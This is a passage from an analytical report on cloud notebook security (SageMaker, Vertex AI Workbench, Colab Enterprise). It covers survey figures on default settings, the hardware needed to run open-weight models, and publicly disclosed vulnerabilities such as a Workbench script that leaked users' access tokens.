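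Real notebooks aren't configured independently, since one administrator may set up all of an organisation's notebooks in the same way. If every organisation did that, the share of organisations would be a much better guide to the typical notebook. Tenable's 90.5% could therefore correspond to anything from about a fifth of notebooks to nearly all of them, depending on how many notebooks each organisation has and how much their settings vary.

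Two reports by Orca Security show how easily this can mislead. SageMaker used to give its storage buckets a predictable name, made from the region and the customer's account number. The 2024 report found that 45% of SageMaker buckets had such a name. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that 86% of organisations had at least one such bucket, and describes this as nearly double the earlier figure, which counted buckets rather than organisations. If 45% of buckets still had such a name, independently of each other, 83% of organisations with three buckets would have at least one, so the share of buckets with predictable names may not have risen.

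Counting machines would be better than counting organisations. Datadog Security Labs' *Exploring Google Cloud Default Service Accounts* (2024) examined thousands of Google virtual machines of all kinds and found that just over a third used the default Compute Engine account. If each Workbench notebook independently had the same chance of keeping the default account, between 70% and 80% of organisations with three or four notebooks would have at least one that used it. Notebooks may be more likely than other virtual machines to use the default account, but Tenable could have found its 77% even if they aren't.

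Using the default account doesn't always give a machine the broad Editor permissions either. Google's access scopes can limit what a machine's credentials can do, whatever role its account has. In Datadog's sample, 13% of all machines had the default account with no scope limit, while 20% had the default scope, which lets a machine read every storage bucket in the project but not change much. In 31% of projects, the default account had no privileged role. Tenable counted all notebooks with the default account, regardless of scope.

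#### Newer figures for SageMaker

Orca Security collected its latest data from over 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows the share of organisations using SageMaker that had each setting, with the 2024 figure where Orca published a comparable one.

| Notebook setting | Is it a default? | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access on | Yes | 98% | 75.8% |
| Direct internet access on | Yes | – | 74.6% |
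| No connection to the customer's own VPC | Yes | – | 70.8% |
| Newer version of the metadata service not required | Yes | 77% | 47.9% |
| Execution role with administrative privileges | No | 4% | 6.3% |

The 2026 report also claims that 80% of organisations using SageMaker keep all five of its main defaults. That can't be right, because one of the five is the metadata setting, which only 47.9% keep. The figures for individual defaults are more useful, but the error is a reason to treat them cautiously too.

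The fall in root access from 98% to 75.8% is probably a real change in what Orca observed, but administrators may not have turned the setting off. The setting belongs to the older notebook instances, so any organisations that moved from those to SageMaker Studio would still count as SageMaker users but would no longer have an instance with root access.

The metadata setting matters less for a notebook than its prominence in these surveys suggests. The newer version of the metadata service requires a program to obtain a token before requesting credentials, which makes it harder for an outsider to trick a web application into fetching them. But code in a notebook cell can obtain the token and then request the credentials itself.

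About seven in ten of these organisations had at least one notebook with no connection to their own VPC, so an investigator couldn't find that notebook's internet traffic in their flow logs.

The figures for individual settings can't show how often they occur together. Since 75.8% of organisations had root access on and 74.6% had direct internet access on, at least half must have had both, though not necessarily on the same notebook. The most worrying combination, an administrative role on a notebook with open internet access, could affect at most 6.3% of the organisations.

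#### Whose accounts the surveys cover

Tenable and Orca sampled organisations that use their own products. These customers may be more careful than average, because they have paid for a tool that warns them about risky settings. They may also be larger and have more notebooks, which makes it more likely that at least one has a risky setting. Both companies have a reason to choose measures that produce large numbers, because they sell products that find these problems.

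Orca's survey included only production environments, where organisations run their live services. Many research notebooks are in separate development or experimental accounts, where administrators often apply looser rules, so the survey may miss some of the least restricted notebooks.

Tenable's next annual report covers notebooks less directly. Its summary, *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), gives no new figures for root access or Workbench, but reports that 18% of organisations had an overprivileged role that AWS's AI services could use. According to Voice&Data's *Tenable report warns of growing AI exposure gap in cloud environments*, the AI findings date from December 2025 or earlier, so Orca's figures are more recent.

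### Defaults that nobody changed

The surveys counted settings but did not record whether or why administrators had chosen them. In Orca's figures, each of the four default settings in the table appeared in between 48% and 76% of organisations, but only 6.3% had given a notebook an administrative role, which someone has to do deliberately. This pattern would be expected if most loose settings simply came with the product.

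The 6.3% does understate how many notebooks have broad permissions, since the ready-made policy from AWS's quick set-up is broad without being administrative.

Defaults can also pass from one service to another, because cloud providers build new services on top of older ones. Tenable compares this layering to the game Jenga. An administrator who accepts the default Compute Engine account for a Workbench notebook is accepting a setting Google originally chose for ordinary virtual machines, and may never have checked what the account can do.

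Changing a default may do little for a provider's existing customers. Datadog Security Labs points out that Google's 2024 change to the default account doesn't apply to older organisations unless they turn it on, and even then it doesn't remove permissions an account already has. AWS added random characters to SageMaker's default bucket names in 2024, but customers had to deal with older buckets themselves.

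The same thing happens outside notebooks. Microsoft's Azure automatically creates long-lived access keys for its AI services, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using Azure left this unchanged. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, long-lived keys are optional, and 17% of organisations used them. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an Azure customer may have a key and never use it, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the default has a strong effect.

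Some administrators will have kept a default deliberately, but a survey of settings can't distinguish them from those who never looked at it. The difference matters to anyone trying to tighten a notebook service, because people who depend on a setting will quickly complain when it changes, while people who never chose it may not notice.

### The need for packages, models and data

Of the loose settings, internet access has the best-documented reason. AWS and Google both list software downloads as a reason for it in their documentation, and Rajavelu's user couldn't install any libraries without it.

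Administrators often can't avoid this by installing the common packages in advance. In the notebooks that Wu and colleagues collected, PyTorch appeared in 71% of the GPU cells, and a handful of other packages were also common. But the notebooks used 717 different packages in all, and 53.5% of GPU cells needed at least one that was not among the 12 most common.

Researchers also download models. Orca found the Hugging Face library for fetching models and datasets at 60.8% of the organisations that build with AI. Installing the library doesn't prove that anyone downloads models with it, but that is its main purpose. A language model's weights can take up tens of gigabytes, and a researcher comparing five models may need all five for one afternoon.

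None of this strictly requires access to the whole internet. An organisation can run an internal copy of a package library and let notebooks connect only to that. It then has to keep the copy up to date and handle requests for missing packages. In Datadog's 2026 sample, 60% of organisations had cloud applications that used a package version less than a day old, so people evidently expect new releases quickly. Datadog recommends waiting before installing new versions, because the community usually finds a hijacked package within a few hours.

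Those figures cover applications rather than notebooks, and private companies may need different packages from those used on GitHub and Kaggle. Still, the evidence that researchers regularly need outside software is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of providing it.

### Losing work when a session closes

After a notebook's machine stops, the user has to rerun the earlier cells or load saved copies of their variables before continuing. Wu and colleagues say that rebuilding everything in a new process takes seconds to minutes each time. They cite earlier research suggesting that people need a response within about a second to keep their train of thought.

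Users can avoid this by leaving the notebook open. Carver and colleagues explain that many do so until the provider reclaims the machine, because shutting down and restarting is a nuisance. Modal (2025), a cloud company that sells GPU notebooks, also says that kernels are often idle, but gives no figures. It has a commercial reason to say so, since it advertises notebooks that pause automatically and restart in seconds.

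People leave unused sessions open even where computing is expensive. Carver and colleagues estimate that Adobe's research cluster costs about $18.3 million a month after discounts. If that cost didn't make people close unused sessions, a security policy that only asks them to do so probably won't either.

Better software might remove much of the reason for configuring notebooks loosely. In a 17.5-hour test on Adobe's workload, Carver and colleagues' system saved over 1,187 GPU-hours, or about 68 GPUs for the whole test. LooseLeaf goes further by loading only the variables that the next cell will use. In notebooks with at least 100 variables in memory, the median GPU cell needed only 4% of them. LooseLeaf loads these onto a GPU while the user is typing and releases the GPU after the cell has run.

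Wu and colleagues report that, in tests on 24 Kaggle notebooks, LooseLeaf reserved 43–70% fewer GPU-hours than a service that holds a GPU for the whole session, and that at least 95% of GPU cells started without a visible delay. Both systems are research prototypes tested by the people who built them, but they show that a service can keep a researcher's variables without reserving a GPU overnight.

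Users keep sessions running for a long time, and some turn off the idle timer, because they fear losing work. That fear is irrelevant to whether a notebook should have internet access or permission to delete a database.

### Why notebooks have broad permissions

The usual explanations for broad permissions are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them. One is that researchers can't predict which data they will need. Someone investigating a fall in sales might start with sales records, find that the fall is confined to one region, and then need that region's delivery times. If the notebook's role covers only the sales records, the cell that requests delivery times fails with a permission error.

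Wu and colleagues similarly describe notebook work as a cycle in which the user examines one result before deciding what to run next. This supports the idea that needs change during a session, but neither their paper nor the Adobe study measured how often researchers need a new data source or how often a narrow role stops them.

Slow approval may also explain loose permissions. If an administrator takes two days to add a permission, a research team has good reason to ask for more than it needs the next time. The published evidence covers only related problems, such as the batch-queue delays that Carver and colleagues mention and the Colab Enterprise user's rejected quota request. Neither case shows how long organisations take to approve data access, so the effect of approval delays on notebook permissions is an inference.

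Shared identities probably make the problem worse. An identity that serves ten people must have every permission that any of them needs, so each person's notebook can do more than that person requires. Google's default account works as a shared identity. It is less clear how many organisations share a SageMaker role among a team, or whether they do so to save work.

In Tenable's 2026 data, 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive, which also suggests neglect. An inactive role keeps its permissions, and someone who needs a role for a new notebook may reuse it. Tenable did not trace how organisations came to have these roles, so this too is only a possible way for a notebook to end up with too many permissions.

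### The researchers' case for open access

Researchers can reasonably argue for loose settings because much of their work is trying things that may not succeed, so they can't list every package and dataset they will need beforehand. A blocked download can stop work for the day, and if the machine has to restart with new settings, the researcher also loses whatever was in memory. An hour of a specialist's time may cost more than many hours of an idle GPU.

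Strict rules can also undermine the security they are meant to provide. A researcher who can't install a package in the organisation's notebook could copy the data to a laptop or to the consumer version of Colab, where the organisation has no network logs and can't set the permissions. It is unclear how often this happens, but an administrator who blocks internet access without offering another way to get packages gives researchers a strong incentive to do it.

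The argument for loose configuration is strongest for outgoing internet access on a notebook that holds public data. A malicious package running there can misuse the GPU and steal the researcher's code, but it can reach little else if the notebook's identity has few permissions. Root access is also fairly easy to justify on a machine with one user and a narrow role, as long as the organisation doesn't rely on monitoring software inside the machine.

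Broad cloud permissions are much harder to justify in this way. A researcher can install a package or run a language model without permission to change every database in a project. Nearly two-thirds of the machines in Datadog's Google sample did not use the default service account, and most of Orca's SageMaker customers had no notebook with an administrative role. Some research needs access to many datasets at once, but most analysis only requires permission to read them, which can be granted without permission to delete them or launch new machines.

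Sensitive data also weakens the case for an open connection. If a notebook can read patient records and connect to any website, a single malicious package can leak those records, however narrow the notebook's other permissions are. A hospital might therefore accept much longer delays in getting new packages than a team working on public images would. If a service hosts both, any single default will be too strict for the image researchers or too loose for the hospital data.

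## What it takes to run model weights in a notebook

Researchers want internet access partly to download models, but a notebook that can download a model can't necessarily run it. The weights have to fit on the disk and in GPU memory, and the customer pays for the machine the whole time it is on. The makers of open-weight models publish the models' sizes, so a researcher or an administrator can work out most of this beforehand.

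### From download to text

Suppose a researcher wants to run a model with 8 billion parameters, as the individual numbers in its weights are called. A few lines of Python start the following sequence:

1. A library requests the weight files from a website such as Hugging Face and saves them to the notebook's disk.
2. The library reads the files and copies the weights into GPU memory.
3. A small program that comes with the model, the tokenizer, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
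4. The GPU processes the whole prompt and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one.
5. The GPU repeats the calculation with the new token included, one token at a time, until the answer is complete.
6. The tokenizer turns the tokens back into text.

The notebook downloads the weights once, as long as the disk keeps the files, and loads them once per session. It needs no internet connection after the download, so an administrator can't stop the model by cutting the connection later.

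### Local weights and remote services

A notebook can also use a model that runs elsewhere. A cell sends the prompt to a company's servers, which run the model and return the text. The weights never reach the notebook and it needs no GPU, so even the cheapest notebook can use the largest models.

Some models are available both as downloadable weights and through a paid service. The French company Mistral AI released a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A notebook user can download several hundred gigabytes of weights or pay for the service by the token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists the price as $0.70 per million tokens of prompt and $2.10 per million tokens of answer.

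The two routes differ in who can stop the model. Mistral planned to monitor use of the preview and automatically block malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. In the same article, Mistral's Pierre Stock says publishing the weights guarantees that nobody can cut off access to the model, because copies will be all over the internet. He presents this as a benefit to organisations that defend against cyberattacks, but it also means that only the people who control the machine can stop a downloaded copy running in a notebook.

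The model may still refuse some requests. Mistral claims that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, though news.at points out that all the test results come from the company. The licence lets users train the model further, which can weaken its refusals.

Local and remote use also differ in their network traffic. Local use begins with one large download and may then produce no outside traffic, while a remote service produces small encrypted exchanges for as long as the researcher uses it.

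An organisation can also run a model on another of its machines and let notebooks send prompts to it. To the researcher this works like a remote service, but the organisation pays for the GPUs and can decide what to log.

### Calculating memory, speed and time

Four formulas cover most of what a researcher needs to know about running a model locally. The first gives the memory for the weights:

**Weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter**

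A byte is eight bits. Many models store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB.

The GPU also needs memory for the text it is working on:

**Cache memory per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number**

A language model processes text through a series of layers. In each layer, it calculates two kinds of list of numbers for every token, called keys and values. The model uses a token's keys to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and the values contain the information it passes on to them. The software keeps both in a cache so that the GPU doesn't have to recalculate them each time the model processes a new token.

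The 2 in the formula stands for the key and the value. The number of key-value heads is the number of key-value pairs each layer stores per token, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. The cache grows with every token in the prompt and the answer. Some recent models compress the cache, so the formula overestimates its size for them.

A third formula limits how quickly the model can produce one answer:

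**Highest single-stream speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

For each new token, the GPU has to read the cache and the weights it needs from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read per second. "Single-stream" means that the GPU is working on one answer. If it works on many answers together, it can read the weights once for all of them, so the total output can be much higher.

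The last formula gives the download time:

**Transfer time = file size ÷ network rate**

Providers quote network rates in bits per second, so the file size has to be multiplied by eight.

The table lists some machines from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* and gives the approximate memory bandwidth of each GPU, which we added. AWS's list covers all of SageMaker, so some machines may not be available for notebooks in every region.

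| GPUs in one machine | Total GPU memory | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One T4 | 16 GB | 0.3 TB per second |
| One A10G | 24 GB | 0.6 TB per second |
| Four A10Gs | 96 GB | 0.6 TB per second |
| Eight A10Gs | 192 GB | 0.6 TB per second |
| Eight A100s of 40 GB | 320 GB | 1.6 TB per second |
| Eight A100s of 80 GB | 640 GB | 2.0 TB per second |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 3.4 TB per second |
| Eight B200s | 1,440 GB | 8 TB per second |

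### Quantisation

Quantisation reduces a model's size by storing its weights with fewer bits. At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, and at 4 bits it takes half a byte.

The drawback is lost precision. In a post about its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, NVIDIA says a number in its 4-bit format can have only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale, which it multiplies by these numbers to approximate the original weights.

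Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.06. With a scale of 0.01, the software stores this weight as 6. A weight of 0.034 becomes 3.4, which the software rounds to 3 and later reads back as 0.03. But if the block also contained a weight of 0.6, the scale would have to be 0.1 to include it, and a weight of 0.02 would round to zero.

This rounding affects some parts of a model more than others, so a "4-bit" file usually keeps the more sensitive parts at 8 or 16 bits. NVIDIA's model has 550 billion parameters, which would take 275 GB if every one used 4 bits. The actual file is 352 GB, compared with 1,121 GB at 16 bits, so quantisation reduced the size by a factor of 3.2 rather than 4. NVIDIA reports that the smaller version matched the original on nearly every benchmark, but the company was testing its own model and method.

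A smaller file doesn't always run faster. On A100 and H100 GPUs, the 4-bit version of the older Mistral Large 3 only matches the speed of the 8-bit version, according to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, part of the official instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Under the speed formula, going from 8 bits to 4 should roughly double the speed limit, but these GPUs can't calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit version still uses less memory on them.

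### 8 billion parameters on one GPU

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, needs 16 GB for its weights at 16 bits. It has 32 layers, eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes to the key-value cache. For 32,768 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, the cache takes about 4.3 GB.

The total is 20.3 GB. A T4 is too small because the weights alone would fill it. An A10G has 24 GB, which leaves 3.7 GB for the software's working memory.

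For a text at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the cache would need 17.2 GB, more than the weights. The total of about 33 GB would no longer fit on an A10G but would fit on one of the 48 GB L40S GPUs that AWS offers in notebook instances. A 13-billion-parameter model, the largest that AWS recommends for those machines, needs 26 GB for its weights at 16 bits, so it should fit on a single L40S with room for a fairly long text.

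An A10G can generate at most about 37 tokens per second with the 8-billion-parameter model (600 GB/s ÷ 16 GB). This limit falls to 30 when the cache is full, because the GPU must also read the cache. Even half that speed would be faster than most people read.

The same GPU could also serve many people at once. If the software itself needed no memory, the 8 GB left after loading the weights would hold about 60,000 tokens of cache, enough for 30 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. By the speed formula, the GPU could produce up to 25 tokens per second for each conversation, or 750 in total. The real figures would be lower, but one of the smallest GPU notebooks could still run a useful chatbot for a small group.

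### 70 billion parameters on one machine

Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 GB for its weights at 16 bits. It has 80 layers but the same number and size of key-value heads, so a cache of 32,768 tokens needs about 10.7 GB. The B200, with 180 GB, is the only GPU in the table that can hold the total of 151 GB by itself. The software can also split the model across the GPUs in one machine, and eight A10Gs together have enough memory.

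At 4 bits, a machine with four A10Gs would be a safer choice than a 48 GB L40S. The formula gives 35 GB for the weights and about 46 GB in total, which should just fit on the L40S. But if the file shrank by a factor of 3.2, as NVIDIA's did, the weights would take up about 44 GB and leave room for at most 13,000 tokens.

Eight A10Gs reading their shares of the 16-bit weights at the same time could generate at most about 34 tokens per second. Four A10Gs with a 44 GB file could generate at most about 55. Actual speeds will be lower because the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer. AWS lists direct connections between GPUs of 600 GB per second for its A100 machines and 900 GB per second for its H100 machine, but none for its A10G machines.

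Published hardware recommendations often call for more memory than these formulas do. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, so at 8 bits its weights should fit on one B200 with about 60 GB to spare, but vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* recommends two. Its example command allows texts of 262,144 tokens and up to 128 requests at once, which explains the extra memory. A researcher with one short prompt at a time could probably manage with less.

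If a model loads but then runs out of memory, lowering the length limit is usually the easiest thing to try. Red Hat's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* describes the default of 262,144 tokens as unnecessary for most purposes, and its example lowers the limit to 32,768 to save memory.

### 1.05 trillion parameters on the largest machines

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, so the formula gives 525 GB at 4 bits. The official 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB, and the 8-bit version is over 1 TB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026).

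Eight 40 GB GPUs have 320 GB in total, which is too little to hold the 4-bit version. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB. By the formula, this would leave 115 GB for the cache and everything else, but the real file leaves only 30 GB, or less than 4 GB per GPU. If the software reserved 5% of each GPU's memory, that would use up the remaining space.

The margin is small enough to depend on the definition of a gigabyte. Memory sizes often use a unit 7% larger than the one used for file sizes, so there could be more room than the calculation suggests. Confirming whether the weights fit would require a test on the machine.

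NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* states that the 16-bit version of Mistral Large 3, an older model, needs several machines. Its 675 billion parameters need 1,350 GB at 16 bits, and one machine with eight B200s has 1,440 GB, so it should fit with a similarly small margin. NVIDIA may have had smaller machines in mind, but an organisation shouldn't count on running Large 4 on eight 80 GB GPUs without trying it first.

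According to Lautier in *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral asks for four B200s or the newer B300s to run the 4-bit version of the model. Four B200s have 720 GB of memory, which leaves about 110 GB after the weights are loaded. SageMaker's B200 machine has eight B200s, enough to run the 8-bit version as well.

#### Smaller files and ordinary memory

Other developers have compressed Large 4 much further. Spider's Web lists a 298 GB version, and Lautier mentions a 233 GB version that stores most weights in about one bit each. The 233 GB version would fit on eight 40 GB GPUs and leave 87 GB free. Lautier notes that nobody has published how much quality these versions lose, so it is unclear whether they are still better than a smaller model at higher precision.

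A model doesn't have to fit entirely in GPU memory. The machine with eight 40 GB GPUs has over 1,100 GB of ordinary memory, and programs such as llama.cpp can keep part of a model there, although ordinary memory is much slower. If it could supply 300 GB per second, the 4-bit version of Large 4 could produce about 10 tokens per second at most. That would be frustrating in conversation but might be acceptable for a program that runs overnight.

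#### Why such a large model can be fairly fast

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses four of them for each token plus one that is always active, as news.at explains. It therefore uses only about 52 billion of its parameters per token. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* gives 49 billion for the October preview, which makes little difference here.

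Using only some of the experts for each token saves time, but all of them still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. At the 4-bit file's average size per parameter, the 52 billion parameters used for each token take up about 30 GB. Eight B200s can read a combined 64 TB per second, which limits generation to about 2,100 tokens per second.

The actual speed is likely to be lower than that. Spider's Web reports that Hugging Face's team ran Large 4 at about 15 tokens per second on an Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. The computer's memory bandwidth is about 819 GB per second, which would limit the 298 GB version to about 55 tokens per second. If the team used that version, it reached roughly a quarter of the limit. The shortfall could be larger with eight GPUs because they also have to exchange data.

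### Download time, disk space and price

The next table compares the cases. It lists the 70-billion-parameter model twice and uses the estimated 44 GB for the 4-bit file. The hourly prices are round assumptions, not AWS's quoted rates, which vary by region.

| Model and precision | File size | Download at 10 Gb per second | Download at 1 Gb per second | GPUs | Assumed price per hour | Cost of eight hours |
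|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 16 bits | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 2 minutes | One A10G | $1.50 | $12 |
| 70 billion, 4 bits | 44 GB | 35 seconds | 6 minutes | Four A10Gs | $7 | $56 |
| 70 billion, 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 minutes | 19 minutes | Eight A10Gs | $20 | $160 |
| Large 4, 4 bits | 610 GB | 8 minutes | 81 minutes | Eight B200s | $120 | $960 |

The website or the disk may be slower than the notebook's network connection. AWS's smallest A10G machine can download at up to 10 Gb per second but can write to its network-attached disk at only 3.5 Gb per second, so saving the 16 GB file would take at least 37 seconds.

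AWS charges for how long a machine is on, whether or not its GPUs are in use. An 81-minute download on the B200 machine would cost about $160 at the assumed price. A researcher can avoid this by downloading the file on a cheap machine, then switching to a large one while keeping the same disk, for example in Workbench.

#### Which limit matters in each case

Few of these limits matter for a model with 8 billion parameters once the notebook has a 24 GB GPU. The file is small, the download is quick and a day's use costs little. The main obstacle may be getting the GPU, since some accounts start with a quota of zero. Session length matters little too, because even in Colab Enterprise's default 18-hour runtime, the model could generate nearly 2 million tokens at 30 tokens per second, as long as the researcher saved the output before Google deleted the machine.

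GPU memory is the main limit on running the 70-billion-parameter model, and quantisation can reduce the assumed cost by about two-thirds. Disk space can also be a limit. Colab Enterprise's default runtime has a 100 GiB disk, which is too small for the 16-bit version. A custom template can provide a larger disk, but not necessarily a suitable GPU. The sample template in Google Cloud's instructions has a 200 GB disk and a single T4, so it could store the 70-billion-parameter model but couldn't hold even the 8-billion-parameter one in GPU memory at 16 bits.

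Most machines have too little GPU memory for Mistral Large 4, and price and quota limit the use of the rest. Leaving the B200 machine on for 30 days would cost about $86,000 at the assumed price. An ordinary research account is unlikely to have the quota for one unless somebody has asked for it. Disk space and download time are inconvenient but much easier to deal with.

#### When a remote service is cheaper

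The assumed $120 for an hour of the B200 machine would buy about 57 million tokens of answers from Mistral's service at $2.10 per million. To match this, the notebook would have to generate nearly 16,000 tokens per second for the whole hour. A busy service might reach that rate by answering many requests at once, but one researcher typing prompts into a notebook will generate far fewer tokens.

Smaller models can be expensive to run locally too. An A10G running the 8-billion-parameter model produces at most 135,000 tokens per hour when it generates one answer at a time. At $1.50 per hour, that is $11 per million tokens, about five times what Mistral charges for answers from a model more than 100 times the size. Running 30 conversations at once on the same GPU could in theory lower the cost to about 56 cents per million tokens.

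Price alone therefore rarely explains why a researcher would run a large model in a notebook. Better reasons include keeping confidential data off another company's servers, changing the model, or studying its internal calculations. Someone using a notebook that another person pays for has no reason to compare prices.

### What ends with the session

Shutting down the machine clears the weights and cache from GPU memory, and the researcher loses any unsaved prompts and answers. The notebook also stops answering any requests from other people.

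Weight files and any changes the researcher made to the model remain after a session ends if they were saved on a Studio workspace volume or a Workbench disk, so a new session can load the model without internet access.

AWS lists about 30 TB of fast local drives on its machines with eight H100s or B200s. Cloud providers normally erase this kind of drive when the machine stops, so a researcher who puts the weights there for faster loading needs another copy elsewhere.

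Restarting a model is simpler than restarting most notebook work. Wu and colleagues point out that a cell running inference needs only the model, the tokenizer and an input, not the tables and charts from earlier in the notebook. A short script could therefore have the model running again within minutes of a new session starting. An administrator who shuts down an unwanted model should also check the disk for weight files and start-up scripts.

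When a notebook that uses a model on a remote service closes, the model keeps running for other customers. The service's API key may remain on the notebook's disk, and anyone who copies the key can use it from another computer until the owner cancels it.

### One machine or several

A notebook with one 24 GB GPU suits models of up to about 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, or perhaps 30 billion at 4 bits. One machine with four or eight GPUs can run a 70-billion-parameter model. The largest machines, with eight 80 GB GPUs or eight B200s, can run models with several hundred billion parameters at reduced precision, and the B200 machine can run Mistral Large 4.

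Few open-weight models therefore need more than one machine if the researcher can get the largest machine and accepts 4-bit or 8-bit weights. Large 4 would need more than one at 16 bits, because its weights would take up 2.1 TB. A researcher who can get only smaller GPUs may also need several machines.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the correction to each weight and a running record of earlier corrections as well as the weights themselves. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model this way would take at least 128 GB, and so require several GPUs instead of one A10G. Methods such as LoRA need far less memory because they train only a small number of added parameters.

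Setting up several machines is also harder. A notebook's kernel runs on one machine, so the researcher has to start the others through the control plane and connect them over a fast network. If the notebook's identity can't start other machines and nobody else provides them, the researcher can only run models that fit on the notebook's machine.

Nobody outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can tell from these calculations whether the leading closed models would run in a notebook, because the companies don't publish parameter counts and outsiders don't know how well the models tolerate quantisation. Eight B200s could hold about 2.5 trillion parameters at the same average size per parameter as the 4-bit version of Large 4, but that would leave no room for a cache.

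## What security researchers have demonstrated

A notebook without a GPU can still hold a senior engineer's credentials. Security researchers look for ways to steal such credentials. They usually attack accounts they control and tell the provider before they publish. A successful demonstration shows that an attack was possible under the conditions they set up, but not how often anyone else has carried it out.

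### A Workbench notebook that leaked its user's credentials

Some Workbench notebooks run with their owner's credentials instead of a service account's. Until early 2026, an attacker could steal those credentials from someone in a different organisation who opened the attacker's notebook, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover*.

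The attacker needed a Google Cloud project containing a notebook that named the victim as its only user. The victim had to open JupyterLab and agree to let Workbench use their Google account. This gave the machine an access token, a temporary credential that lets software act as the user. The attacker could then misuse a start-up script that Google had built into the machine to send themselves the token.

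Google had blocked direct remote logins, custom scripts and custom containers on these notebooks to protect the owner's credentials, but one of Google's own scripts leaked the token.

The victim's employer could have done little to prevent the theft, because the machine and its network were in the attacker's project. Strict settings on the employer's own notebooks would have made no difference. The damage depended mostly on what the victim could do in Google Cloud.

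Tenable describes the result as a full account takeover, which slightly overstates it. The attacker gets an access token, not a password, and Google's tokens normally expire after about an hour. Still, that is long enough to copy a lot of data or, with an administrator's token, to create a new identity that outlasts the token.

Tenable reported the flaw on 23 November 2025. Google accepted it as a serious bug ten days later, paid Tenable a reward in January, and said on 17 February 2026 that it had fixed it. Google's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-2244 (reproduced in GCVE, 2026), gives the affected period as 21 July 2025 to 30 January 2026, so the flaw existed for about four months before Tenable reported it.

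Google removed the script from new Workbench machines and stopped the control plane from accepting the settings the attack relied on. Customers didn't have to do anything, and updating their own notebooks wouldn't have protected them, because the attack used the attacker's notebook.

Workbench still lets notebooks use their owner's credentials. Since 9 September 2026, users have also been able to choose their own account for scheduled notebook runs, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*.

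It isn't known whether anyone used the flaw before Google fixed it. According to GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the flaw's exploitation as "none" in February, but that means only that the agency knew of no attacks. A victim's employer might not have noticed an attack, because requests made with a stolen token would look like the employee's own. Google could have searched for misuse more easily, but neither its register entry nor Tenable's timeline mentions a search.

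### Other notebook flaws disclosed in 2026

In July, Google disclosed a more severe flaw affecting Colab Enterprise and two data services, BigQuery and Dataform. A missing permission check could let a logged-in attacker take over another customer's code repository, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) for BigQuery. The dates and severity score in the table below come from *CVE-2026-14934* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

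A shared Colab Enterprise notebook normally uses the credentials of whoever runs it. If the attacker could edit a notebook in the stolen repository, the attacker's code might have run with the permissions of the next person to use that notebook. Google's notice is too brief to show whether this was possible.

Two other flaws were in software that researchers may use from a notebook. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its AI platform describe one in the Vertex AI Python library that let an attacker hide a script in a dataset or in model evaluation results. The script could then run in the victim's Jupyter or Colab environment.

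The other flaw was in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for recording training runs. The tool used predictable names for its storage buckets, so an outsider could create a bucket with the expected name before the customer did, then steal or tamper with the customer's models, or run code in the customer's environment. Orca's surveys counted SageMaker buckets with predictable names, which can matter because of attacks like this one.

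| Flaw | Where it was | Affected dates or versions | Severity | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2244 | Workbench | 21 July 2025 to 30 January 2026 | High (8.4 out of 10) | Nothing |
| CVE-2026-14934 | Colab Enterprise, BigQuery and Dataform | October 2025 to 10 May 2026 | Critical (9.4 out of 10) | Nothing |
| CVE-2026-2472 | Python library for Vertex AI | Versions before 1.131.0 | High | Update the library |
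| CVE-2026-2473 | Vertex AI Experiments | Version 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0 | High | Nothing, according to Google |

Google released the corrected Python library in December 2025, but a Workbench disk keeps installed software between sessions, so an old copy can remain for months on a notebook that nobody updates. The fix for Vertex AI Experiments also came in a numbered version, so administrators should check which version their notebooks have, even though Google does not require them to take any action.

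### Findings on nearby Vertex AI services

Two other findings from early 2026 depend on code on a managed machine being able to use the machine's attached identity. Neither finding concerns notebooks, but code in a notebook can do the same.

In both cases, that identity was a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources. Customers rarely deal with these accounts directly.

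#### XM Cyber and the read-only user

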